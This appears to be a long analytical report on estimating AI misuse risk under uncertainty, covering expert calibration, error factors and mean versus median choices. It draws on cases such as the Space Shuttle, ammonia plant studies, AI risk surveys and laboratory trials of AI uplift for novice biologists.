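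These percentages are the chance that the true risk lies on the other side of the break-even point, given what the developer knows, not the chance of an attack. In the example with an error factor of 10, there is a 12.5% chance that restricting the model would have been better, but even if that were the case, most years would pass without an attack.

The table depends on several assumptions, and most of the ways they are likely to be wrong would make a reversal more likely. One assumption is that the estimate is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower. If a developer's estimates are typically half the true risk, the break-even factor of 5 is really 2.5, and at an error factor of 10 the chance of reversal rises from 12.5% to 26%. *The Green Book* requires officials to correct for such optimism at the start, using the errors in their past forecasts.

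The table also takes the stated interval at face value. Britton and colleagues warn that experts who are asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values nearer the 25th and 75th. A stated error factor of 3 would then really be about 15, and the chance of reversal in the example would be 16% instead of 0.8%. (The next two sections examine which error factors are realistic.)

The formula also treats the benefit as certain. If the benefit has an error factor of 3 and the harm one of 10, with independent errors, their ratio has an error factor of about 13, and the chance of reversal is 15%. The change is fairly small because the error in the harm estimate accounts for most of the combined error.

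A more basic limitation is that an error factor usually describes only uncertainty about the numbers in a risk model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes this from uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure and whether it leaves something out. For structure, it recommends repeating the calculation with the alternative assumptions that experts consider credible. A developer could calculate one break-even factor assuming that attackers work alone and another assuming that they share methods, though neither would account for an attack route that nobody has thought of.

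### How errors accumulate

Suppose the developer in the example built its estimate from four inputs:

- five groups a year attempt an attack of this kind
- 10% of them would use the model if it were public
- the model adds one percentage point to the chance that such a group succeeds
- a successful attack causes $200 billion of damage

Multiplying the first three inputs gives the 0.5% chance, and multiplying that by the damage gives the expected harm of $1 billion a year. Suppose each of the four inputs has an error factor of 3, which would be quite good for estimates like these.

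If the errors in the four inputs are independent, an input that is too high will often offset another that is too low. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the inputs' logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. With four equal variances, the total variance is four times as large, so the standard deviation doubles. Doubling the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale squares the error factor, so if each input has an error factor of 3, the product has an error factor of 3², or 9.

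If the errors are fully correlated, they don't cancel. When one input is three times too low, so are the others, and the product has an error factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. If the logarithms of every pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the error factor is about 32.

| Errors in the four inputs | Error factor of the expected harm | Chance of reversal at a break-even factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
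| Independent | 9 | 11% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 32 | 22% |
| Fully correlated | 81 | 27% |

An error factor of 3 in any single input alone gives only a 0.8% chance of reversing the decision, so a developer that checked its inputs one at a time would conclude that the decision was safe.

Errors in two probability estimates can be correlated even when the events are independent. Drouin and colleagues describe two valves of the same type in a reactor, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. The valves may fail independently, but engineers estimate both failure rates from the same data, so if the true rate is higher than they think for one valve, it is higher for both. In their example, the average estimate of a valve's failure probability is 1.5 in a thousand. Squaring that average puts the chance that both fail at about 2.3 in a million, but accounting for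 the shared uncertainty raises the average to 6 in a million. The variance, a measure of how uncertain the result is, rises about fiftyfold.

Estimates of AI misuse have the same problem if one panel supplies all the inputs. Experts who underrate attackers' abilities will probably underestimate how many groups attempt an attack, how many of them use the model and how much it helps them. An analyst who simulates the result with random values for each input should therefore draw the values of related inputs together. Drouin and colleagues recommend drawing one failure rate in each round of the simulation and using it for both valves.

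They also point out that analysts who ignore shared uncertainty may discard accident sequences they should keep, because analysts keep a model manageable by discarding sequences whose estimated frequency is below a cut-off. A developer can make the same mistake by dropping an attack scenario because its estimated probability is the product of several small ones.

### Why the choice of mean or median matters

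The mean of a lognormal quantity is e^(σ²/2) times its median. This ratio is 1.25 at an error factor of 3, about 2.7 at 10 and about 8.5 at 30.

The choice between the median and the mean can change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose the developer with a limit of one added percentage point has a median estimate of 0.5 points and an error factor of 10. It may release the model if it uses the median, but not if it uses the mean, which is 1.3 points. When benefits are compared with harms, both summaries lead to the same decision at this error factor, because the mean harm of $2.7 billion is still below the benefit of $5 billion. They would lead to different decisions at error factors above about 19.

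Correlation between input errors can also reverse a decision. With the four inputs above, the mean harm is $2.4 billion a year if the errors are independent and $9.3 billion if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The median is $1 billion in both cases, but a developer that uses the mean should release the model in the first case and restrict it in the second.

The usual argument for the mean is that it gives the chance people should act on. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack and a 10% chance that it adds 10 points. The median is 0.1 points, but given both possibilities, the developer should expect the release to add the mean, 1.09 points (90% of 0.1 plus 10% of 10).

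A decision that is probably right can still be a bad bet, because the chance of reversal measures how likely the decision is to be wrong but not by how much. In the threshold case with a break-even factor of 2 and an error factor of 10, there is a 69% chance that the true risk is below the limit. The mean risk is still above the limit because, if the estimate is too low, it may be far too low.

US nuclear regulators generally compare mean risk estimates with their limits. Drouin and colleagues explain that the safety goals were written with means in mind, and that a mean reflects the uncertainty in an estimate to some extent. They cite a 1997 paper in which the regulator found that the mean typically falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in reactor studies. For a lognormal distribution, that corresponds to error factors of about 6 to 16.

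The mean depends heavily on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence. It also rises as the interval widens. A developer that reports an error factor of 30 gets a mean three times as high as one that reports 10 with the same median, which gives developers a reason to understate their uncertainty. The median avoids these problems but ignores how bad the tail is. For a decision about catastrophic harm, the mean seems the better default, provided that someone other than the developer checks the width of the interval. If the mean and the median lead to different decisions, the result depends on the tail, and the developer should say so.

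Before comparing an expert's estimate with a limit, the analyst also has to know whether it is a mean, a median or a mode (the single most likely value). Elicitation procedures often ask for a "best guess", which could be any of the three. They are equal for a symmetrical bell curve but can be very far apart for a lognormal distribution. The table applies each reading to a best guess of $1 billion of expected harm a year, with an error factor of 10 and a benefit of $5 billion.

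| What the expert meant by $1 billion | Median harm | Mean harm | Chance that restricting was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | 3% |
| The median | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | 12.5% |
| The mode | $7.1 billion | $18.9 billion | 60% |

Britton and colleagues found the same problem in a hypothetical choice between two engineering designs. One used an established part with a mean of 50 failures per million hours. The other used two redundant branches with estimated rates of 150 and 200 failures per million hours. Which design carried less risk depended on whether the analyst treated the branch estimates as means, medians or modes.

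They say that aerospace analysts usually treat a single reported figure as the mean, often without a strong reason. If an analyst then widens the error factor from 3 to 9 because the data are poor, the median falls by about half, so allowing for more uncertainty makes the part look more reliable. They recommend treating the figure as the median instead. An analyst who does this with an expert's figure can still follow the nuclear regulators' practice by calculating the mean from the median and comparing that mean with the limit.

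Asking experts for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles is safer because it avoids the ambiguity. Britton and colleagues also want analysts to plot the resulting curve and show it to the experts, who are mostly used to symmetrical distributions. An expert who meant $1 billion as the most likely value can then see that the curve has a mean of nearly $19 billion, and object before anyone uses that number to make the decision.

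## How wrong expert estimates are where the answers became known

A single 90% interval, from an expert's 5th to 95th percentile, can't show whether the expert is overconfident, because even a well-calibrated expert's intervals miss the true value one time in ten. A dozen intervals begin to show a pattern. The true values for rare disasters seldom become known, so most of the evidence about experts' errors comes from ordinary quantities in their own fields. A few industries also have enough recorded accidents to compare with analysts' predictions.

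### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to test experts before relying on them, now known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the procedure:

1. The analyst writes about ten calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will, for instance from a forthcoming official report.
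2. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every calibration question, and for the questions that the study is really about.
3. The analyst calculates a score for statistical accuracy. This is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly through bad luck.
4. A second score, for informativeness, measures how narrowly the expert concentrates probability, compared with a broad distribution that covers the whole panel's answers.
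5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff, and averages the remaining experts' distributions in proportion to their scores.

If three of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% intervals, the accuracy score is 0.07, because a well-calibrated expert would miss at least three 7% of the time. With four misses the score would be 0.01, and with five it would be 0.002. The full score also checks how many answers fall above and below the medians. An expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide intervals, so there is also an informativeness score that rewards narrower ones. But it usually varies only about threefold within a panel, while the accuracy score varies by several orders of magnitude, so narrow intervals can't make up for frequent misses.

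In a study of the North American Great Lakes, nine experts estimated the damage from invasive species brought in by ships. They also answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. All nine had strong professional credentials, but their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. An equally weighted average of the panel scored 0.044. A performance-weighted average, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.928, but it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights. Both averages gave similar medians for the damage, but the equally weighted intervals were 34% wider.

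### How often the intervals contain the truth

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies of this kind from 2006 to early 2015, on subjects from volcanic eruptions to airport safety. Of 320 experts, 87 had an accuracy score above 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. More than half scored below 0.005. The share above 0.05 hardly changed as the collection grew. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports 133 of 516 experts above it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses the final version of the collection, which has 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 calibration questions.

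In the ten-question example, five misses gave a score of 0.002, so a typical expert in these studies did roughly as badly as someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002), citing a 1982 review, similarly reports that many people's 90% intervals contain the true value 40% to 60% of the time.

In one example, an expert on space debris estimated how many trackable objects entered orbit in each of 26 years, giving a 90% interval for each. Eighteen of the true values fell outside those intervals, when two or three would be expected.

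### How much wider the intervals should be

The lognormal model from the previous section gives a correction for a capture rate of 50%, assuming that the expert's median is sound and only the interval's width is wrong.

1. An expert states an error factor of k. On a logarithmic scale, the interval extends ln k on either side of the median.
2. If such intervals contain the truth half the time, they cover the middle 50% of the real distribution of errors. On a normal curve, the middle 50% extends 0.674 standard deviations each way, so the real standard deviation is ln k ÷ 0.674.
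3. A true 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. That is 1.645 ÷ 0.674, or about 2.44, times ln k.
4. Multiplying a logarithm by 2.44 raises the original number to the power of 2.44.

true error factor = k^2.44

This is why a stated error factor of 3 became about 15 in the previous section, and why a stated factor of 2 becomes about 5. The table shows the same calculation for other capture rates.

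| Stated error factor | 80% of intervals contain the truth | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 23 | 51 | 160 |
| 10 | 19 | 90 | 270 | 1,400 |

The bottom row probably overcorrects, because someone who states an error factor of 10 has already admitted to knowing little and may be less overconfident than someone who states 2. The top rows matter more in practice. In the previous section, the developer's decision to release passed the test if the error factor was below the break-even factor of 5. With a capture rate of 50%, it passes only if the experts state an error factor below 1.9.

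Clemen and Lichtendahl describe work from 1994 in which Alexander Shlyakhter used past errors to estimate an "inflation factor" for widening experts' distributions. The 2.44 is an inflation factor of this kind, applied on a logarithmic scale. It is easy to use when nothing is known about the individual experts, as is usual. But it widens every expert's intervals by the same factor, so in a panel like the Great Lakes one it would widen the best expert's intervals needlessly and leave the worst expert's far too narrow.

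Clemen and Lichtendahl instead estimate each expert's bias from that expert's record, with separate corrections for the median and each side of the interval. In their data from seven space-debris experts, the upper side needed far more widening than the lower. For a new expert from the same field, the corrections would change percentiles of 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and 1,202. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because all the questions concerned one yearly series, and an expert who misjudged one year would tend to misjudge the next. The asymmetry still matters for risk estimates, because setting the upper end too low is usually the more dangerous error.

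Correcting experts' estimates after they give them can also change what the experts say. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that an expert may come to suspect the correction. An expert who does could give even narrower intervals to compensate.

Widening ranges by a fixed factor has another weakness, because a capture rate measures how often the ranges miss but not by how much. For one year, the space-debris expert gave a median of 375 objects and a 5th percentile of 298, but the true number was 12. The 2.44 correction would lower the 5th percentile only to about 214.

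### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even when nobody knows the right answer, analysts can learn about errors by giving the same problem to several teams. If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven experienced teams, from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch institute TNO, assessed the same ammonia storage plant. It had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten smaller pressurised tanks, pipelines, and facilities for loading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff. Six teams estimated yearly frequencies for the same eleven accidents, while the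 seventh used a method without probabilities.

For the accident in the middle of the range, the highest estimate was about 150 times the lowest. Some of this gap arose because the teams interpreted the task differently. For one pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team counted only the 20 hours a year when it thought the pipe was in use. The organisers therefore specified the pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

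| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | After agreeing on assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Failure of the ship loading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |
| Failure of the truck loading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Agreeing on assumptions greatly narrowed the spread for pipes, and the median ratio across all eleven accidents fell to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck loading arm, but their figures show two more large exceptions, the ship loading arm and the truck's tank. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

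The truck loading arm is the most useful case for anyone estimating misuse, because it shows that splitting a problem into parts doesn't add information about the parts nobody has measured. One team divided the accident into four causes but had failure data for only one. It guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's estimate, the ratio would have been 40.

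If six estimates come from a lognormal distribution, a 44-fold range between the highest and lowest is typical of an error factor of about 12. That factor leaves out any error that all the teams shared. The teams were professionals who had decades of records on pipes and tanks and worked from agreed assumptions. Their own error ranges would probably not have revealed errors this large, because in an earlier European exercise on system reliability, each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

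How much the disagreement mattered depended on the decision. The project used an invented, unusually dense population around the plant. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the death toll ran from 20 to 2,000. All of these exceeded the Dutch limit of 10 at that frequency, so every team would have found the plant unacceptable. But the teams would have given a planner conflicting advice about where to allow houses. One team estimated that gas from a ruptured pressurised tank could kill people up to 570 metres away, while another estimated 3,800 metres.

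### The Space Shuttle and other systems that later failed

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people estimated the probability of disaster beforehand and disasters followed. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities, and management gave the lowest. Feynman reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident.

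NASA later reconstructed the Shuttle's past risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) combined the agency's mature risk model with knowledge from 30 years of flights, and found that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the reconstructed risk of the first flight as 1 in 12 and compares it with earlier predictions, including two analyses known as Wiggins and Weatherwax.

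| Source of the early estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Reconstructed risk ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 83 to 830 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3 |

The reconstruction is an estimate and may be somewhat too high. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of loss, NASA would have had only a 12% chance of completing the 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster. The flight record alone is enough to reject management's figure, because at 1 in 100,000 the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights is about one in a million. The record is consistent with the engineers' figure, since at a constant 1 in 100 the chance of two or more losses is 39%. The engineers were still probably too optimistic, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 based on the average over the whole programme,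 or 8 based on the reconstruction for the first flight.

Management's error looks more like a failure of incentives or communication than of estimation, since the engineers worked on the same vehicle. But better analysis would not have removed all of the error. Benjamin and colleagues took NASA's model and removed what was learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They found that just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found with what was known then. Before the 87th flight, the ratio was still about three.

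Similar ratios appear elsewhere. The first full risk study of nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world had three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate, and the first two came within the first 4,000. For new rockets, the ratio of initial risk to the part that came from known causes depended on how new the design really was. It was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which was developed in a great hurry, and about one for the American Delta, whose designers had replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor.

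This evidence is weaker than it looks. Three core melts is a small sample, and there would be about a 4% chance of at least that many even if the reactor study had been right. The study was also about American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet one. People look back at old predictions mainly after something has gone wrong, so overestimates of risk get less attention. Still, the errors are in the same direction, plausibly because analysts can only add up the failures they have thought of.

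For the developer with a break-even factor of 5 and an error factor of 10, a median four times too low, as in the reactor study, would raise the chance of the decision being reversed from 12.5% to 44%.

### How much better methods help

Defenders of expert judgement can argue, with partial support from the data, that much of this evidence comes from individuals and that training, structured procedures and performance weights reduce the errors.

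Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies in which training reduced overconfidence about quantities but never removed it. Asking experts to imagine extreme outcomes also helps somewhat. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, recommend asking for upper and lower bounds before a best estimate, because people otherwise stay too close to the first number they think of. Murray and colleagues use this order in their AI studies.

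Averaging several experts' estimates is more reliable than using one. When the truth lies between their estimates, the errors partly cancel, and Rae and Alexander show that the error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the experts' average error. But averaging gains nothing if all the experts err on the same side. For example, asking more Shuttle managers would not have corrected the figure of 1 in 100,000. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the experts share an error like this.

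The method of averaging matters too. Suppose one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and excludes every value either expert thought likely. Averaging the two probability distributions spreads the result from 0 to 11, which preserves their disagreement. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that the first method, averaging percentiles, failed the 5% accuracy test in 18 of 33 studies.

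Averaging experts' distributions also gives a better central estimate than averaging their medians. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across the whole database, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a performance-weighted one.

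Performance weights have a more mixed record on intervals. Researchers test them by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and scoring the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies on a combined score for accuracy and informativeness. Their average accuracy score was lower (0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights), but their intervals were narrower, and the gain in informativeness more than offset the loss in accuracy.

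When testing whether a decision is robust, an interval that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, so an equally weighted average of full distributions may be good enough. Those scores don't prove that either average is well calibrated, because a test on two or three remaining questions can hardly detect overconfidence.

The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight had no weight in some splits and full weight in others. Earlier tests by other researchers had reached conflicting conclusions, and the favourable result for the 49 studies comes from a team that included Cooke, who helped invent the method.

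Experts differ in accuracy by more than luck would explain. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded 95% of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce that result in two or three. Reputation is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, because experts' ratings of each other follow experience and publications but not performance, according to Colson and Cooke.

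The 2.44 correction therefore fits a single expert's interval or an average of percentiles. A combined distribution is already wider because it includes the experts' disagreement, so applying the full correction could widen it too much.

### From ordinary quantities to rare events

Nearly all the calibration questions concern quantities that someone later counted or measured. Researchers have long disputed whether skill at these questions carries over to estimating the probability of a catastrophe. In an exchange that Rae and Alexander describe, Bolger and Rowe doubt that it does. They argue that calibration questions mainly reward skill at expressing uncertainty, so a person who knows little about the subject can outscore a specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reward good calibration, and that there is no reason to think it disappears when the question changes.

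Cooke's answer is reasonable when the questions are similar, but it is weaker for rare events. Rae and Alexander point out that people become skilled at a task when they regularly learn how well they did, and people who estimate the risk of rare accidents almost never find out. Even insurance underwriters, tested on the kind of death rates they saw at work, did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander would give experts special standing only where the experts understand the causes well, as an engineer does with the load on a bridge.

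Colson and Cooke make a similar distinction. They write that experts should ideally estimate something measurable in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans, and that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on behaviour. A misuse estimate includes both how often novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, which is measurable, and how many groups will decide to attempt an attack, which is a matter of behaviour.

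The final probability is also nearly impossible to score. Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. Ten years without an attack would be 99% likely if they were right and 90% likely if the true chance were 1 in 100, so a decade without one would barely help show which figure is right. Analysts can partly get around this by asking experts calibration questions about the inputs, such as the result of an unpublished laboratory trial or the number of ransomware incidents in the next quarter. The answers would test how well experts judge the steps of an attack, but not whether those are the right steps. Analysts may overlook a route to a weapon, which would make the estimated risk of misuse too low, or an obstacle that stops most attackers, which would make it too high.

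These cases give no reason to think that estimates of rare events are more accurate than estimates of ordinary quantities. The ammonia teams had better data than anyone has on AI misuse, and the typical spread of their estimates still implied an error factor of about 12. An error factor of 10 is therefore a sensible starting point for a misuse estimate based on expert judgement, and a developer should have calibration results to justify using 2 or 3. Because the Shuttle and reactor estimates were also too low, the developer should repeat the test with its central estimate multiplied by about four.

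## How far AI risk estimates disagree, and how tested ones have fared

Published estimates of catastrophic AI risk can differ by a factor of 100 or more, partly because researchers have asked about different events. Nobody can score most of these estimates yet, because the periods they cover have not ended. Forecasters have also predicted what AI models would be able to do and how much the models would help novices in a laboratory, and some of those results are now known. Forecasters mostly underestimated what the models could do, but in the one large laboratory trial they overestimated how well people using the models would perform.

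### What the surveys asked

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

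The panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered a shorter period and much smaller disasters, and its experts judged 24 types of AI risk separately. The table compares the two studies with an older one, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

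| Study | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Median of 3% from AI experts, 0.38% from superforecasters |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median expert: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| LEAP, 2026 | The same | By 2030 | Median expert: 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |
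| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median expert: 62% |
| Delphi, 2025 | One type of AI risk causes over a million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or something comparable | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Panel mean: above 10% for 18 of 24 types, 21.5% for the highest |

The Delphi panel's highest estimate, 21.5% within five years, is over 20 times LEAP's estimate for 2030 with rapid progress and about 270 times the one with slow progress, but it also covers far less severe outcomes. LEAP's estimates are for the death of 10% of humanity, more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study would count a $100 billion loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

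LEAP's question about smaller events is a better match because it has the same $100 billion limit. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, close to many of the Delphi figures.

The Delphi panel was still the more pessimistic of the two. Its figures are for single types of risk, so the chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the largest of them. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The Delphi figures are also means, whereas LEAP's are medians.

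The number of risks above 10% depends heavily on the severity scale. In pilot tests, the researchers set the lower limit for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss was neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". Because of small changes like this, the researchers warn about risks near the 10% mark, such as false information at 12.8%.

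The panel also considered a scenario in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Its estimates stayed above 10% for only five risks, and the highest were 12%. The researchers kept the description of these precautions short, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

The choice of experts probably mattered too. Some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nomination and rating by field may both have favored people who were more worried than average.

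In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters all answered the same questions, so differences in definition can't explain their disagreement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although they spent months trying to persuade each other and the organisers paid them for persuading others.

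A developer can't use any of these figures directly in a break-even calculation, because they describe the total risk from AI, not the risk that one release adds. The gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios is closer to a marginal risk, but those scenarios describe two futures for the whole field.

### A laboratory trial and the forecasts of its result

One common concern is that an AI model could guide a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a pathogen. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested part of this between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google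 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Researchers asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

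| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the group with AI was about five times the actual rate. The virologists' median was nearly eight times the actual rate, and the superforecasters' was three times. However, the rate is uncertain because it is based on only four successes. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13%, so the median forecast could have been too high by a factor of 2 to 13.

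Marginal risk depends on how much AI added. The whole sample's median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, the virologists' imply 10 and the superforecasters' imply 8. The actual difference was a loss of 1.4 points (95% interval roughly −10 to +7), so all three forecasts look too high.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the ratio of the two success rates. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 implied by the median forecasts. They had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

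Other results from the trial suggest AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

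Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "large" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, although most forecasters had greatly overestimated how well the novices would do.

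The forecasters reacted similarly to an imagined future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In a risk model that multiplies its inputs, making novices five times as likely to succeed would make the risk from novices five times as high. They probably attributed much of the risk to skilled people and accidents, which novices' laboratory results would hardly affect.

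### Better answers without better laboratory work

Computer-based tests gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

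The study was smaller than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. All knew whether they were supposed to have AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, a fourfold gain is too large to dismiss as noise. Newer models can't explain the gap between the two studies, since participants in both used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

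The choice between these results could decide whether a developer releases a model. In the trial, 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it raises that rate by about 2.8 percentage points. A developer who assumed that the ratio of 4.16 also held in the laboratory would estimate an increase of about 21 points, 7.5 times as much. That difference is enough to reverse a decision with a break-even factor of 5.

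Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when a model is wrong or what to ask next. The models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial may also understate what AI could do for an attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so more skilled users could probably get more help. Four in ten people in the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find a fault in an experiment. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, adds in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025.

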